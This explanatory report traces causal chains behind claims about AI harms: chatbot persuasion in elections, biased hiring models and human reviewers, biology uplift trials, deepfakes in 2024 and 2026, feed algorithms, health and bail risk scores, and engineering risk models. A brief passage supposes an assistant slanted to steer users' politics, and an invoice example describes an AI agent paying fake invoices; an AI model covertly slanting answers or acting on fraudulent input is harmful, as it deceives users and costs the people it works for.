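### From ten points to an electorate

The trials provide two of the numbers in the dilution formula, the average effect and the share of it that persists, but the share of people reached has to be assumed. The table is based on the assumption that one point on the preference scale equals one percentage point of the vote. It shows how much a candidate's vote share would change if the effect were ten points (the gap between opposing chatbots) or five points (the movement produced by a single chatbot).

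| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Share of the effect that persists | Change from a ten-point effect | Change from a five-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one third | 0.03 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | one third | 0.33 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | all of it | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | one third | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

In an electorate of 10 million, a change of 0.17 points is about 17,000 votes. If those voters all switch from the rival candidate, the margin changes by about 33,000, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That could decide a close election but not an ordinary one. If both campaigns reached equal numbers of voters with equally persuasive chatbots, the effects would roughly cancel out.

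Reach is the most uncertain number in the table. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, it was below 1%. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck, since their participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average. Participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew the AI would try to persuade them, and one referee suspected that people willing to talk to a chatbot might be unusually open to its arguments.

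A campaign would not need to recruit anyone if it could influence an assistant that millions of people already ask about politics. Neither would a company that slanted its own assistant. In either case, the top row of the table is too optimistic and the bottom row becomes conceivable. But these trials did not test whether a slant too subtle to notice would persuade people as well as a chatbot instructed to argue for one side.

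Changes in stated preference also don't show what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tests a later link by asking people to sign real British petitions or donate money after talking to an AI. Signing a petition is still much easier than voting, and participants can sign while the arguments are fresh. The researchers also controlled what people heard in the trials. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that people in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore the chatbot.

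### Language models that screen job applicants

Audits with matched applications test the first link of the hiring chain. In recent audits, details suggesting an applicant's race or gender often affect the results, but which applicants they help varies between audits.

In their audit, Gao and colleagues found that newer models mostly favoured Black names or neither group. They found a similar reversal for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo called back men 1.9 percentage points more often than women, but of the 12 later models, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also describes scoring in favour of women as widespread.

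Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men when they asked a different question. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into matching male and female versions and asked five models to estimate each applicant's salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

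The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives, some models still gave men higher estimates because of the name, title and pronouns. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. A company that removed names from applications would therefore leave part of the gap in place if men and women describe themselves differently.

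These results are compatible, because a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. An audit of one decision therefore cannot establish that the model is fair in another. Results also depend on the setting. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding realistic details about the company produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the models had instructions to avoid bias.

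Older results can also mislead people who quote them as current. In 2024, University of Washington researchers found that three models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time, but Gao and colleagues found no significant advantage for such names in any model released since 2024. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many interviews anyone lost.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

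A biased score harms an applicant only if someone acts on it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. That review protects applicants only if the reviewers catch the bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with the help of a simulated AI system programmed to prefer certain races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI. They followed the system's preferences when it was moderately biased, and still chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time when it was severely biased.

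That 90% overstates the system's influence, because reviewers would sometimes have made the recommended choice anyway. If they would choose the system's preferred candidate half the time without advice, then following the system in 80% of decisions and judging for themselves in the other 20% would produce 90% agreement.

A simple formula shows how much of a model's bias survives this step. If reviewers follow the model in a share *f* of decisions, and make the rest as they would have without it, then

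final gap = f × model's gap + (1 − f) × reviewers' own gap.

The table applies it to the models with the largest gaps in each direction in Gao and colleagues' audit, and uses the 1.6 points in favour of White names from the earlier field experiment on American employers as the reviewers' own gap. Positive numbers favour White names and negative numbers favour Black names.

| Share of decisions that follow the model | Final gap with GPT-3.5-turbo | Final gap with Llama-3.1-8B |
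|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 20% | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| 50% | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| 80% | +2.0 | −2.1 |
| 100% | +2.1 | −3.0 |

The reviewers' behaviour hardly matters with the older model, because they and the model have similar biases. But with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, the gap disappears if reviewers follow the model about 35% of the time and reverses if they follow it more often. An audit of the model alone therefore cannot show how large the final gap will be or which group it will hurt.

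The formula assumes that reviewers overrule the model without regard to race. If they overrule it mainly when it rejects white applicants, they could add a bias of their own. Experiments should therefore record which recommendations reviewers overrule, as well as how many.

Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at a list of AI-suggested candidates before searching for others themselves. Recruiters working without the list produced a fairer balance of men and women than the AI alone, and those who looked at the list before searching produced the fairest balance.

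Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so this was not a randomised trial and those vacancies may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters and lets them search far beyond the AI's suggestions, whereas participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could see cues to race and chose from a small set of candidates. The two studies suggest that human review can work, but that a company should not assume it does just because a person makes the final decision.

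Employers may be able to reduce bias by having reviewers first take a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. HR Dive reports that bias fell by 13% among participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who began with such a test. That would leave most of the bias in place, so fixing the model would probably do more. Neither study tracked whether applicants got jobs, and Jobindex does not know which of the candidates its recruiters contacted were eventually hired.

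### AI help with biological tasks

The claim that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack depends partly on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with only the other tools they have. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a group that has the internet with a group that has both the internet and a language model.

Two early trials found no statistically significant benefit from access to a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan attacks in fictional scenarios, some with a model and some without, and experts scored the plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists and 50 students. Those with access to GPT-4 scored higher for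 accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

Those results are now out of date because the models have improved so much. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people with only the internet scored an average of 25% on a written planning task, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems they could solve at a computer.

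Practical work gave a different result. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

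This trial is good evidence that a high score on written questions does not translate directly into laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that the models were no help. The completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes would have changed the comparison. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than double. The models were from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show what effect current ones would have.

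Even a large uplift in the laboratory would leave most of the chain untested. Someone has to want to carry out an attack, get help from a model despite its safeguards, obtain what they need, avoid detection, and turn a laboratory success into something that harms many people. Volunteers in a supervised trial have legal access to equipment and no reason to hide. Some of these links may be far weaker than the ones researchers have tested, but researchers cannot ethically test the whole chain. And if a trial finds no uplift among novices, a model might still help people who already have the practical skills and lack only a piece of knowledge.

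### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. This claim is also a chain, and it holds only if the warnings make people care less about present harms, this loss of concern leads governments and companies to do less about them, and more people suffer as a result.

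Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the link between warnings and concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

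This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Attention may also be scarcer in institutions than in people's minds. A parliamentary committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation that funds research on extinction cannot spend the same money on research into biased hiring. Critics who believe that distraction happens in institutions need evidence from hearings, laws and budgets on whether interest in catastrophe took money and time from work on present harms or brought in more of both.

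## Studies of outcomes in the real world

A causal chain can fail even when good evidence supports every link, as heart specialists learned in 1989. They knew that people who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the whole chain by counting deaths. Researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found that they suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. They then randomly assigned that 75% to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755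 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per thousand patients.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient in the comparison. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs killed people in some other way. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), which reports the full results, does not explain the mechanism. It also reports no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, so a doctor watching for warning signs would have seen nothing wrong. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial early too, partly because of excess deaths in the first two weeks.

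CAST is a reason to measure the final outcome wherever possible, whether the claim is that AI helps or that it harms. Few studies of AI come close to CAST in doing this.

### The 2024 elections, link by link

Nobody can randomly assign fakes to whole national elections, so researchers have mostly compared predictions with what happened. Some predictions for 2024 were dramatic. Calvet-Bademunt recounts that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, described deepfakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, the computer scientist Hany Farid predicted that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the election, but did not know how much. His prediction was almost impossible to disprove, because one changed vote would count as an impact.

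Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the larger fears against WIRED magazine's list of AI uses in that year's elections around the world. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

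The researchers estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Forgers also had cheaper methods. One American project that recorded misinformation about the election found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-made content. By the but-for test, AI therefore added little to the first link of the election chain, in which someone makes a convincing fake. But the estimate is for a single fake. A few hundred dollars would not deter a campaign, though it might deter a teenager, and anyone who wanted a thousand different fakes would save a lot by using AI. The 78 cases contain little evidence that anyone worked on that scale in 2024.

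AI helps even less with the second link, reaching voters. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the bottleneck, since AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but not to spread. The year's most famous fake, a phone message in President Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, went to at most 20,000 voters. A hired impersonator could have recorded it, and the caller would have had to phone everyone on the list either way.

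They also think that people mostly believe misinformation that fits their existing views. If so, committed partisans believe fakes most easily, and their votes are the hardest to change.

The evidence on votes comes mainly from ordinary campaigning. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments and nine new ones, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, eight months of online advertising to 2 million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout, which a smaller experiment would have missed. This research shows how hard votes are to move, but it doesn't show what AI can do because it didn't test forged recordings or chatbots. In the chatbot trials, chatbots moved opinions by several points, but the participants were paid to talk to them.

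The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in Britain or France. The prediction that AI would visibly swing major national elections in 2024 therefore looks wrong. The case against it is stronger for the production and reach of fakes than for their effect on votes, because nobody measured how many votes any of the 78 fakes changed.

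### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were using far more AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 figure of at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. The average was about $620,000 per ad, thousands of times what Kapoor and Narayanan thought a fake would cost to make by hand, so most of the money probably went on showing the ads. The campaigns bought the reach that most of the 2024 fakes lacked. Still, $137 million is only about 1% of the $15 billion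 that campaigns and other groups spent in the 2024 cycle.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI-made text and images from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. The amount rose significantly, challengers produced more than incumbents, and state laws on deceptive AI content made no measurable difference overall. The study's detection software makes mistakes, and much of what it finds is harmless, such as a policy page that a candidate drafted with a chatbot.

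Before the 2026 US midterms, strategists and experts said that AI-generated political ads appeared to work, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. After the vote, NPR published Javaid's (2026) *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans had suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won a Senate seat in Texas.

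These results refute the idea that deepfakes reliably defeat their targets, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, or by less if the ads annoyed people into supporting him. Parties also lose for many reasons, and a party that expects to lose may try new kinds of advertising. The strategists who called the ads effective also could not know how the targets would have done without them.

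Chatbots also gave people information about the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the election, and an audit in which answers about how, when and where to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate. If each of those adults asked one such question, about four to six in every thousand American adults got a wrong answer. Only some of the errors would have stopped anyone from voting, and some people would have checked the answer. The effect on a national result is small, and smaller still if the errors affected both parties' voters, though a wrong polling date matters a great deal to the person who relies on it.

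### What election studies could miss

Some people doubt the reassuring reading of 2024. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned midway through the year against a false sense of security. The studies described so far could miss fakes that nobody detects, effects too small to measure, and damage to public trust.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED's list of known deepfakes may have many gaps, although another list, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. Journalists and opponents have many chances to notice a fake that reaches millions of people, so a large undetected effect on a national election would probably need many small fakes rather than one big one. A fake is more likely to go unnoticed in a local election. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* says that the findings from 2024 might not apply to local elections, and that a lack of data made AI's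 impact hard to assess anywhere. One candidate for mayor in Louisiana blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake advertisement. He may be right, but losing candidates have a motive to say so.

Small effects are a problem of arithmetic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people in each group, where *p* is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and *d* is the change in that share. If *p* is 0.5, detecting a one-point change takes about 40,000 people per group, and detecting a tenth of a point takes 4 million. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, or about a hundredth of a point. A trial that could detect an effect of that size would need 400 million people per group. Researchers can shrink these numbers by taking account of how people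 voted before, but even a tenfold reduction would leave 40 million.

No trial will ever rule out the possibility that AI decided a very close election. The same is true of rain, a badly designed ballot paper or a candidate catching a cold, so the possibility is less alarming than it sounds. Someone who argues only that AI could have decided such an election has given up the claim that made the subject frightening, that AI would matter much more than these other factors.

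Lost trust is a separate harm that can occur without changing any votes, so an election study that counts only changed votes would miss it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate. Politicians can also exploit the doubt by calling real evidence fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that genuine photographs of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris were fake, although thousands of people had been there.

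The cause of the distrust is hard to identify, though. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Many of them may have seen more warnings about fakes than actual fakes. Simon and Altay argue that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in elections and satisfaction with democracy. This is also a multi-step causal claim, and it needs the same evidence as the claim about fakes. Researchers could compare people who see fakes, people who see warnings about fakes and people who see neither.

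### 112 suspected AI fakes in Britain

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) follow individual fakes along the causal chain. They took 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026 and asked four questions about each in order, stopping when an item failed one.

| Test | Dropped | Left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
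| Is it false in a way that matters to what people understand? | 17 | 95 | 85% |
| Could acting on it have consequences? | 19 | 76 | 80% |
| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | 52 | 68% |
| Could the believers act on it, and might they want to? | 6 | 46 | 88% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 41%, or 46 out of 112. (The study's overall count gives the first number as 18, a difference of one item that changes little.) Each rate is conditional on passing the earlier tests, so this is the chain rule with counts instead of guesses.

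An AI-made picture showed Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, in American custody. It failed the first test because he really was in custody. A picture of a supercar that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires was false, but nobody who believed it would do anything important because of it. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical. Many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived far from its path.

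Belief was the weakest link, and the cruise-ship video shows why view counts are a poor measure of harm. One of the items that passed all four tests was an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital. Elon Musk shared the image, which had more than 1.7 million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues thought it could help to trigger or justify violence.

Full Fact chooses claims partly because they are spreading widely or could hurt people, so the 41% pass rate can't be taken as the share of all AI fakes that cause harm. A random sample of AI fakes would probably have a much lower pass rate. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a part in only 33 of the items, and almost certain in another 13. Human impersonators may have made some of the rest. The study's judgments of belief also relied largely on online responses, and people who comment may be more or less gullible than those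 who scroll past.

Passing the last test means only that an item had the potential to cause harm. The study's method requires earlier research to have linked similar claims to similar effects, so the evidence for the final link comes from other cases. One fake image accused a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting of faking his wounds. The study rated it as capable of provoking abuse serious enough to damage his health, but found no evidence that it had done so. Nobody has measured how often items with this potential actually cause the harm in question. If one in ten of the 46 items did, the rate for the whole sample would be 4%, and if one in a thousand did, it would be 0.04%.

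The study's claim about trust has a similar gap. Its scoring method counts every seriously misleading item as adding to the public's reasons for distrust, without measuring anyone's trust.

### Changing what people see on social media

Recommendation algorithms determine which posts each user of a social network sees, and critics have long blamed them for political hatred. Researchers have been able to study this effect through large experiments on real users. Before the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw.

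*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment that replaced the algorithm with a feed showing the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and dislike of the other party did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and it also found no measurable change in attitudes. A third experiment, which Simon and Altay describe, removed political advertisements for the last six weeks before the election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or feelings about the candidates.

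In the two feed experiments, the link from the algorithm to what people saw was strong, but the link from there to what they thought failed. This is much more informative than finding only that there was no effect, which could also have meant that the algorithm didn't change anyone's feed.

But in the 2020 feed experiment, the comparison group of users who kept Meta's algorithm were using an emergency version of it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its standard algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The experiment may therefore have made the standard algorithm look better than it was.

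Later trials on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people during the 2024 campaign. Within ten days, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. The extension may have had an effect where the 2020 experiments did not because it targeted one kind of post, while they changed the whole feed.

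*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that helps explain the earlier null results. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched the algorithm off did not become less so. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

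The experiment on Meta's feeds mainly tested switching the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. Its null result is good evidence that removing the algorithm for three months would not have reduced polarisation in 2020, but it does little to show that the algorithm had never affected anyone. Even on X, however, switching the algorithm on did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one, and neither trial there measured votes.

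### A health score that measured the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest case of research that traces a biased algorithm through to unequal treatment. It studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race to make these predictions.

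The assumption failed because Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Lower predicted costs gave Black patients lower scores, and so a smaller chance of extra help. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to put them forward automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

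The researchers could trace so many of the links because they had the scores, medical records and enrolment decisions for the same people. Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost. This change reduced their measure of bias by 84%, so the original proxy was probably causing most of it.

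The chain they established ends with unequal access to the programme, not illness or death, and the link between access and health could be weak. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 patients with complex needs to a well-known programme of extra help in Camden, New Jersey, or to ordinary care. Within six months, 62.3% of those in the programme were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the others. This was a different programme, and patients can benefit from extra help even if they return to hospital. Denying people a service because of a faulty score is unfair whether or not the service works. But a claim that the software made Black patients sicker needs evidence that the help they missed would have made them healthier.

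### Judges who overrule the score

Courts in many American states give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Supporters expected the scores to reduce jail populations without endangering the public, while critics expected them to lead judges to jail more Black defendants. Both predictions depend on judges following the scores.

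In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects using data on more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on the racial gap in detention. The supporters' and critics' causal chains failed at the same step, because both assumed that judges would keep following the assessments.

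An overall result like this can hide how judges treat particular defendants. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to reject a recommendation against cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. Judges' discretion was supposed to protect defendants from biased scores, but in this case it introduced another bias.

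*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's score in some cases and not in others. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but there was little change in the differences between races. A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the score alone, or a language model alone, would have made them less accurate.

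*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia sometimes followed risk scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Reoffending did not clearly fall, partly because the judges continued to show leniency to young defendants, whom the software rated as risky. The judges thought young people deserved lighter sentences, a consideration that a prediction of reoffending leaves out, so their leniency was not simply a mistake.

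As with hiring models, the final harm depends on what people do with the score. The doctors and the Kentucky judges were all trained professionals who could overrule the software. The doctors left most of a biased score's effect in place, while the judges gradually returned to deciding as they had before.

### How to read a null result

A study can find "no significant effect" when there is a real one, though people often quote the phrase as if it meant "no effect". The Dane County trial covered about 1,900 cases. By the formula above, if the judge would set cash bail in about a quarter of cases, a trial this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six percentage points. It would fail to detect a three-point change about two times in three. Across 10,000 defendants, a change that size would affect 300 people. Researchers should report the range of effects consistent with their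 data, so that readers can see whether it includes one large enough to worry about.

The chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if there is one, is called its statistical power. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an algorithm has an effect of that size and that it has none. A study with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds nothing. The probability of the effect is now

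(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the study had only 10% power, the same calculation would give 49%, so she would have learned almost nothing. Ten small studies that each find no significant effect can easily be weaker evidence than one large study with the same result, especially if the small ones share a flaw, even though ten studies may sound more convincing.

A null result also comes from a particular time and particular systems. The 2020 experiments tested one company's algorithms during one campaign, while the company was taking emergency measures. The reviews of the 2024 elections covered image and voice generators that developers have since improved, and a period when campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertising. These findings are still evidence about 2026 and later, but their weight depends on whether the link in the causal chain that failed then would fail now.

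It therefore matters which link failed. If Kentucky passed a law that made the scores binding, its judges' habits would no longer protect anyone from a biased score, and Stevenson's null result would stop being reassuring. Similarly, if the fakes of 2024 failed because they reached too few people, $187 million of advertising removes that obstacle, but if they failed because voters rarely change their votes, more advertising will achieve little. A campaign could find out which explanation is right by showing its AI-made ads in some randomly chosen districts and ordinary ads in others, then comparing the election results.

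## Engineering risk models and safety cases

Engineers often have to judge a causal chain before anyone has observed its outcome. Nuclear engineers can't run trials to measure how often reactors melt down, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Some AI researchers now want to judge AI systems in a similar way.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, depending on whether each safeguard works. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and criminals send it 100 fake invoices a year. The agent accepts one in ten of the fakes. An employee must approve each payment but misses one in 20 of the fakes the agent accepts. The bank then fails to stop one in five of those that reach it.

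| What happens | Calculation | Fakes a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects the invoice | 100 × 0.9 | 90 |
| The employee stops it | 100 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 9.5 |
| The bank stops it | 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The criminals get the money | 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.1 |

The company should expect to lose money this way about once in ten years. Each row applies the chain rule, with a yearly frequency in place of the first probability. In a comment on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a reader who had drawn such diagrams for reactors describes adding up every sequence that ended in core damage. To save money, the reader did no further work on sequences below a chosen frequency.

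Fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, can supply the numbers for an event tree's branches. For the employee's mistake, the tree might be:

employee misses a fake = nobody looks at the invoice **or** somebody looks and is fooled

If nobody checks 2% of these invoices, and someone checks another 3% but is fooled, the total is 5%, which is the 1 in 20 in the event tree.

### The Reactor Safety Study

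The idea of calculating a disaster's probability from its steps is older than these diagrams. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 memorandum by a statistician at General Electric, which ran reactors for the American government. The statistician proposed examining each event in the "chain of events" that leads to a disaster and then combining the results. Eight months later the company found that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff struggled to think of every way a reactor might fail, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood the other group's subject.

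In 1972, the government tried again to estimate the risk from commercial reactors. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of more than 50 people, who used event trees and fault trees. Their report, the Reactor Safety Study, came out in October 1975 and was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment on nuclear power. This method calculates both how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

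Common-cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as failures of several components from shared root causes, were a serious difficulty for engineering risk models. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, but if every failure comes from a flood that disables both, they fail together one time in 100. Engineers cannot distinguish these cases using separate failure records for each pump, because each pump fails equally often in both.

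The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* includes an appendix on techniques for bounding the probability of such failures. But a compromise estimate of one in 1,000 for the pumps could still be ten times too high or too low. One such failure occurred in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned the cables of many safety systems at once.

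Omitted paths are worse, because the calculation contains no sign of them. In the invoice example, criminals could persuade the company to change a real supplier's bank details, and the agent would then pay them without seeing a fake invoice. If this works once every two years, the company loses money 0.6 times a year instead of 0.1, even if the original numbers were accurate. The experiment with the pruned car diagram suggests that even experts may not notice such a gap. Before the study, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the government's nuclear regulator, doubted that analysts could be sure they had considered the ways a reactor might fail.

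These doubts mattered because people treated the study as proof of safety. According to an NRC history, some officials had wanted that from the start, and the summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Congressman Morris Udall said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that supporters were using the study to help pass a law limiting companies' liability for accidents.

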